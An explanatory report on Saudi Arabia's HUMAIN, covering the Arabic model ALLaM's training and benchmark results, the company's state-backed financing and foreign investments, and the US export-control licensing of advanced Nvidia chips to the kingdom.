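HUMAIN's best-known model, ALLaM, came from SDAIA. The paper *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model's developers taught Arabic to Llama 2, an open model that Meta had trained mostly on English. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 had 32,000 tokens, few of them suited to Arabic, so it often split Arabic words into single letters. This made Arabic slower and more expensive to process, and the model could take in less of it at once.

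The researchers first built an Arabic vocabulary and added its tokens to Llama 2's, for a total of 61,568 tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and had no lists for the new ones. They started each new token with the average of the lists for the smaller pieces Llama 2 would have split it into. The model learned much faster from this starting point than from random numbers.

They then continued the model's training on 1.2 trillion tokens, or half that for the largest version. About 55% of the text was English, to keep the model from losing what it had learned, and 45% was Arabic. Good Arabic text was scarce, so the team produced half of the Arabic portion by machine-translating English. The translations helped the model connect the two languages, but they presumably also brought in English-language subjects and assumptions, which is awkward for a project meant to support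 Arab culture.

SDAIA made versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from Llama 2. It also trained versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters from scratch, first on English and then on the mixture. In 2024 the team reported the best results up to then on several Arabic tests, including exam questions and a test of cultural knowledge. Competing models at the time included Llama 3 and Qwen 2, which are now several generations old.

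More recent comparisons are less favourable to ALLaM. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives scores for a 7-billion-parameter ALLaM and for Jais 2, a family of Arabic models from the UAE. On ArabicMMLU, a set of exam questions, ALLaM scored 72.5%, close to the 74.0% of a Jais 2 model of similar size but well below the 81.3% of the largest Jais 2. On ArabCulture, ALLaM scored 36% and the similar-sized Jais model 69%. ALLaM beat that model on another cultural test and on a programming test, so neither is clearly ahead. These results are for a small ALLaM and don't establish how good the larger ones are.

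HUMAIN launched its chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, in August 2025 with the 34-billion-parameter model ALLaM. That month, Nacar (2025) put 23 prompts to it five times each and had three American models score the 115 answers from 1 to 5, as reported in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*. The chatbot averaged 4.74 in formal Arabic and 4.92 in tasks that mixed Arabic with English or with Arabic in Latin letters. It did worse in dialects, and often replied in English, for instance, when a question about the weather was asked in the dialect of central Arabia.

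Nacar gives an overall dialect score of 4.21, but the scores for the five dialects range from 2.73 for Levantine to about 3.8 for the two Saudi dialects and Egyptian. The overall score is higher than all five, so it is either wrong or not an average of them. The test also didn't compare ALLaM with any rival chatbot. The American models used as judges could evidently handle Arabic well enough to grade ALLaM's answers, which suggests that HUMAIN will have to compete on local hosting and control as much as on language.

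In November 2025, HUMAIN announced that it would use Nvidia's open Nemotron technology to train HUMAIN Chat (HUMAIN, 2025), so the current chatbot may rely less on SDAIA's work. The company's owners now describe ALLaM as multimodal, meaning it handles more than text. HUMAIN also sells AI laptops called Horizon and a business product called HUMAIN One.

HUMAIN promotes the chatbot as reflecting Islamic and Arab culture and values, but it does not seem to have published a list of subjects that the chatbot must avoid. In the 2025 test, the chatbot reliably refused harmful requests and resisted attempts to trick it into ignoring its instructions. None of the published examples is about the royal family, imprisoned activists or religious dissent. How the chatbot handles those subjects matters because people in Saudi Arabia have gone to prison for what they wrote online.

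### Who pays

PIF paid for most of HUMAIN's early growth but is now trying to spend less. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock the fund has been explicit that its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign".

The oil company Aramco is making the largest new contribution. In return for its 49% stake, it is putting in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*). The cash alone would value HUMAIN at about $5.3 billion. The true valuation is higher because of the other assets, but the companies have not said what those are worth. Aramco also plans to use HUMAIN's computing in its own operations, so it will be a customer as well as an owner.

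This deal shifts the cost within the state more than it brings in private money. The government directly owns more than 80% of Aramco, and PIF and its subsidiaries own most of the rest.

HUMAIN's next lender was also a state body, the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), which agreed on 8 November 2026 to lend it up to SAR 2.5 billion ($667 million). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) splits the sum into $293 million for GPUs that would use about 25 MW and $373 million for substations, lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW. The loans follow a non-binding framework from January 2026, under which Infra might provide up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW.

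Any sensible developer would build the grid first and buy the chips late, because grid works take years and last for decades, while GPUs lose value quickly. This is a simpler explanation for the larger loan than Nexithon Technologies' view that it is a bet on power connections becoming scarcer than chips. The GPU loan comes to roughly $23,000 per chip, which probably does not cover the full price of top-end systems.

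Private investment is still mostly under discussion. HUMAIN plans a $2.5 billion fund to help pay for the 250 MW it is building with Al Moammar, but the fund's managers can't approach investors until the Saudi market regulator approves it. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the American investment firms Blackstone and BlackRock were in preliminary talks to commit billions of dollars. Outside capital, especially from America, is attractive partly because it might make Washington more willing to supply chips.

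HUMAIN is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reported no definitive timetable. Davis pointed out that a 2029 listing would come mid-construction, with most of the spending still ahead. A listing would at least require HUMAIN to publish audited accounts, which would show how much of its revenue comes from the Saudi state.

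The money raised so far, from Aramco's cash and Infra's loans, adds up to only $3.3 billion. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if developers deliver only about half of the capacity they have announced. HUMAIN does not have to raise all of that, since other companies are building too, but it has the largest plans.

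### Stakes in foreign AI companies

HUMAIN is investing abroad while it looks for money at home. It put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI shortly afterwards, and HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX shares. Kingdom Holding, the investment company of Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, had invested about $800 million in xAI by the end of 2024. It also held shares in Twitter, later renamed X, which xAI absorbed in 2025. PIF owns about 17% of Kingdom Holding, so the state has an interest in that stake too.

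HUMAIN uses some of its investments to find tenants for its data centres. In November 2025 it led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, an American company that makes video-generating models. Luma in turn contracted to buy all of the first 100 MW from HUMAIN's joint venture with AMD and Cisco, according to AllMind's *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture*. HUMAIN and Luma also announced Project Halo, a 2 GW cluster, according to Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington*. HUMAIN is in effect helping to fund its own customer, which can work if Luma becomes profitable, but until then Luma's order is poor evidence of independent demand.

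HUMAIN wants to do this on a larger scale through a $10 billion venture fund, which Amin says could launch by the end of 2026. The fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates described this as industrial policy in the form of a venture fund.

These stakes can bring the kingdom tenants, jobs and a share of any profits, but they give it little control over the technology. HUMAIN and xAI agreed to make xAI's chatbot, Grok, available across Saudi Arabia. Even if Grok runs in a data centre outside Riyadh, xAI, an American company, will decide how to train it and when to change it.

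## On what terms does the United States let advanced chips into Saudi Arabia?

The United States approves advanced chips for Saudi Arabia case by case, in limited numbers and under conditions it has not published. The only publicly known quantity approved for HUMAIN is the equivalent of 35,000 top-end Nvidia GPUs, enough for 2% to 4% of the capacity the company wants by 2030. The neighbouring UAE got easier terms in July 2026. In November, the United States made it harder for data centres anywhere in the world to serve Chinese companies.

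### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. The controls cover Nvidia's GPUs, even though the chips are made in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology. The controls still apply after the sale, so HUMAIN could not freely ship its chips to another country.

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The newer GB300 can do about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 60,000. BIS controls data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones.

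Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends largely on where it is going. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, which BIS drew up out of concern about missile technology and later used to decide which destinations require a licence for AI chips. Treatment is strictest for Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and easiest for Group A:5, which covers close partners.

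The exporter normally applies for the licence, and BIS consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy. According to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*, the White House's National Security Council also took part in HUMAIN's case, and the communications ministry, SDAIA and HUMAIN represented the Saudi side.

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as limits on who may use the chips, security standards for the building, regular reports and inspections. In January 2026 it published conditions for selling China older chips such as Nvidia's H200. The buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the US, according to the Federal Register.

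### From controls on China to a cap on Saudi Arabia

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could still try to get them through other countries, so in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to most of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. American companies could sell to both countries with a licence, but a large order could wait for months while officials decided what safeguards to demand.

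In its last days in office, the administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could import chips fairly freely, China and other embargoed countries could not import them at all, and most other countries, including Saudi Arabia, could import them only up to a cap.

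The cap for each middle-tier country was 50,000 H100-class GPUs, or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with Washington, according to Tom's Hardware. Chips imported under a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted towards the cap, but a buyer could import up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and these did not count. According to BIS guidance, a company that met strict security requirements could become a "validated end user" with its own allocation outside the national cap.

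*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the caps could backfire by pushing countries such as Saudi Arabia towards Chinese technology, especially open models.

The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, the day Trump arrived in Riyadh and two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Saudi buyers still needed licences during this period.

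### The November 2025 approval

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership on 18 November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. The agreement created a framework for cooperation but did not remove the need for licences. The next day the Commerce Department authorised HUMAIN and G42, the UAE's main AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

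This was generous by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, so HUMAIN alone received more than the rule's highest national cap. Under the old rule, it would have needed validated end-user status to get that many.

The conditions on G42 and Humain remain secret. Hawkins reported for Bloomberg, in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* (2025), that the bilateral agreements include terms to keep sensitive technology from reaching "foreign adversary nations", but that people familiar with them would not describe the conditions on the two companies.

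The most detailed account comes from Al Majalla, a Saudi-owned magazine. It reports that the US prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres, and that the two sides negotiated over where to store the chips, who could have access to them and which network they would join. Riyadh accepted some American monitoring but rejected anything that compromised its "technological sovereignty". The magazine puts the purchase at nearly 18,000 chips. Nvidia had announced 18,000 as HUMAIN's first phase in May 2025, so the purchase is probably part of the 35,000.

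Mohammed Soliman, who supports the sale, urged the Commerce Department in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute to publish its security requirements and set a timetable for deliveries. GPUs lose value quickly, so a delay of several months between approval and delivery is expensive for the buyer.

Commerce does not appear to have announced any further approval for HUMAIN or said how many of the 35,000 chips have arrived. Some controlled chips have clearly arrived, since HUMAIN's Nvidia and AMD clusters were both running by September 2026. The AMD chips may count towards the approval, which is for the "equivalent" of GB300s, or they may have come under a separate licence.

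### How far do 35,000 chips go?

HUMAIN's October 2026 plan for Nvidia chips covers about 27,000 GPUs and 84 MW, or 3.1 kW per GPU. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 109 MW, which is 3.6% of HUMAIN's 3 GW target for 2030.

That average mixes two generations of chips. The 14 MW of Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the GB300, would power 7,000 chips if each used two kilowatts. That would leave 70 MW for 20,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, or 3.5 kilowatts each. Commerce set HUMAIN's limit in GB300s, so two kilowatts is probably the better figure for the approval. It also matches the Middle East Institute's estimate of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt.

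| Assumed power per chip, with cooling and networking | Power for 35,000 chips | Share of the 3 GW target | Approvals of this size needed for 3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kW (all GB300s) | 70 MW | 2.3% | About 43 |
| 3.1 kW (the October 2026 mix) | 109 MW | 3.6% | About 28 |

The October plan may need more than Commerce has approved. A Vera Rubin chip does at least twice as many 4-bit operations per second as a GB300, so 20,000 of them would count as at least 40,000 GB300s. HUMAIN could stay within its limit if the unnamed American customer, which is to get 50 of the 70 MW, obtained its own licence. Selling capacity to American companies may therefore help HUMAIN with licences as well as revenue.

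### Why the UAE has easier access

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5. It was the first Arab country to get that status, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The Emirati government and approved companies can now import advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, Reuters, 2026).

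The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, including during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. According to Freifeld, it also noted that the UAE was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and had more than $1 trillion invested in the US.

Saudi Arabia did not have A:5 status in September 2026, and there is no sign that this has changed since. The US government has not explained why. One likely reason is that G42 started building trust earlier. Around 2024 it promised US lawmakers to stop buying Chinese equipment and to sell its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. HUMAIN was founded in 2025 and has no comparable American shareholder.

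How long G42 keeps its access may also depend on American ownership. The company's exemption lasts only until 2027 unless it changes its structure, and its executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, according to Hancock. Soliman told her that HUMAIN is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

A minority American stake would not remove HUMAIN's need for licences, because the requirement depends on the country the chips are going to. It might still make approval easier, since an American investor would see the company's accounts and be subject to US law. A majority stake would reassure the US government more, but PIF would have to give up control of a company it founded to give the kingdom its own AI. For now, HUMAIN has brought in Aramco instead of an American investor.

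### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced GPU could legally rent one abroad, sending it instructions and receiving the results remotely. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

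A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this route. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know that the centre will give significant computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts recommendation systems like those that online shops use, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

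"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800) or 200 GB300s (12,000,000 ÷ 60,000). Two hundred GB300s use about 0.4 MW, so Chinese customers renting two-fifths of HUMAIN's existing 1.1 MW Nvidia cloud could be enough to exceed that threshold. The Diffusion Rule had been less strict on small purchases, letting a middle-tier buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

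The rule also covers changes made after delivery. Suppose a Saudi operator imports GB300s to serve local banks and a year later rents 300 of them to Alibaba's Saudi subsidiary. The operator would then need a licence, even though the chips have not moved, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is Chinese. It would still need one if it split the work between two sites but ran them as one system, because the threshold applies across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster.

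Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commerce has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a downgrade in their export status. The Saudi government has a reason to police private operators as well as HUMAIN, because one careless company could harm the whole country's access to chips.

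Before the rule appeared, Nvidia was already imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on overseas cloud partners, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Such a quota would still let Chinese customers use almost half of a data centre, which at any large site is far above the new legal threshold. Nvidia has since warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

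### Saudi links with Chinese AI

Alibaba Cloud has run data centres in Riyadh since 2022 through a joint venture with Saudi partners, and Huawei opened a cloud region there in 2023. HUMAIN's potential customers therefore include companies that already work with Chinese suppliers, and Chinese firms' local subsidiaries might want to rent its GPUs, though this does not show that any American chips have leaked.

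In 2024 Prosperity7, Aramco's venture capital arm, joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models. In January 2025 the US added Zhipu to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for helping to modernise China's military. Prosperity7 supplied money, not chips, but the investment is more awkward for HUMAIN now that Aramco owns part of HUMAIN.

KAUST, the Saudi research university, has worked closely with Chinese institutions. In 2023 its researchers helped build AceGPT, an Arabic language model, with colleagues in Shenzhen. The Financial Times reported that year that some KAUST staff feared these ties could lead the university to lose access to American chips. Research partners in China could use Saudi computing power if they get logins to a Saudi supercomputer, and a modest project would stay well below the new threshold.

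Saudi organisations also use Chinese models. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Aramco had installed one from DeepSeek in its main data centre. American labs lose business this way, but an open model running on a Saudi server need not send any data or computing power to China. The November rule does not seem to cover the use of Chinese models, because it concerns where the customer is headquartered, not who made the model.

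HUMAIN has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, according to Hawkins. The promise is useful and fairly easy to check, but it does not stop HUMAIN from serving Chinese customers, and it does not bind Aramco, KAUST or private Saudi data centres.

The best-known suspected leak of American chips involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Reuters' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reported that Washington planned to blacklist the company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged chip smuggling to China, according to AFP's *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026).

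*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, over three times the capacity of all Saudi data centres at the start of 2026. No comparable case involving Saudi Arabia is public, although until recently the kingdom had few advanced chips that could be diverted.

### Should Washington sell more?

Soliman argues that the US should sell the chips because the contest with China depends on total computing power, which the US can expand faster with Gulf partners than alone. American companies would gain customers, and Saudi data centres would run on American hardware and software. The sales would also give Washington leverage, because HUMAIN needs new chips every few years and would be left with ageing GPUs if it broke the conditions. That leverage is strongest if the US approves chips in stages and checks each batch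 before allowing the next.

The argument that Saudi Arabia would otherwise fill its data centres with Chinese chips is less convincing. Chinese AI companies have been renting so many American chips abroad that Washington wrote a new rule in response. China probably does not have enough good chips to supply gigawatts of Saudi data centres as well as its own companies.

Security hawks in the Trump administration have warned that chips or AI systems in the Gulf could benefit China's military. Smuggling from a large site is probably a smaller risk than remote access, because a rack of 72 GB300s weighs more than a tonne and an inspector can count the racks. Remote access is harder to detect because a Chinese company can rent computing power through a front company in a third country and look like any other customer. Inspectors would have to examine contracts, payments and who owns each customer,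 and they would depend heavily on HUMAIN's cooperation.

The known American conditions deal with China and do not cover how the Saudi state treats its own citizens. Even if Saudi Arabia complied with them fully, a government that imprisons people for what they write online would still have a lot of computing power. Capping the number of chips would do little to prevent surveillance, since a few hundred GPUs could scan a great many Arabic posts. Washington would need to set conditions on how the Saudi government uses the chips, and Riyadh would probably reject those as an attack on its sovereignty.

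US approval of chip sales to China weakens the argument for being strict with Saudi Arabia. The US approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If all of them were H200s, their combined processing performance (TPP) would equal that of about 240,000 GB300s, nearly seven times HUMAIN's limit. China cannot legally buy the GB300, so any diverted from Saudi Arabia would still matter, but it would take a large number to add much to what the US has already approved.

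Inspections could narrow the disagreement about leakage, which is partly factual. If BIS repeatedly found every chip in place and traced HUMAIN's large tenants to owners outside China, bigger approvals would be easy to defend. Finding a hidden Chinese tenant would be a good reason to stop approving exports. HUMAIN already has to report to BIS, which could, without revealing any company's secrets, publish the number of chips delivered, the number inspected and the share used by American customers.
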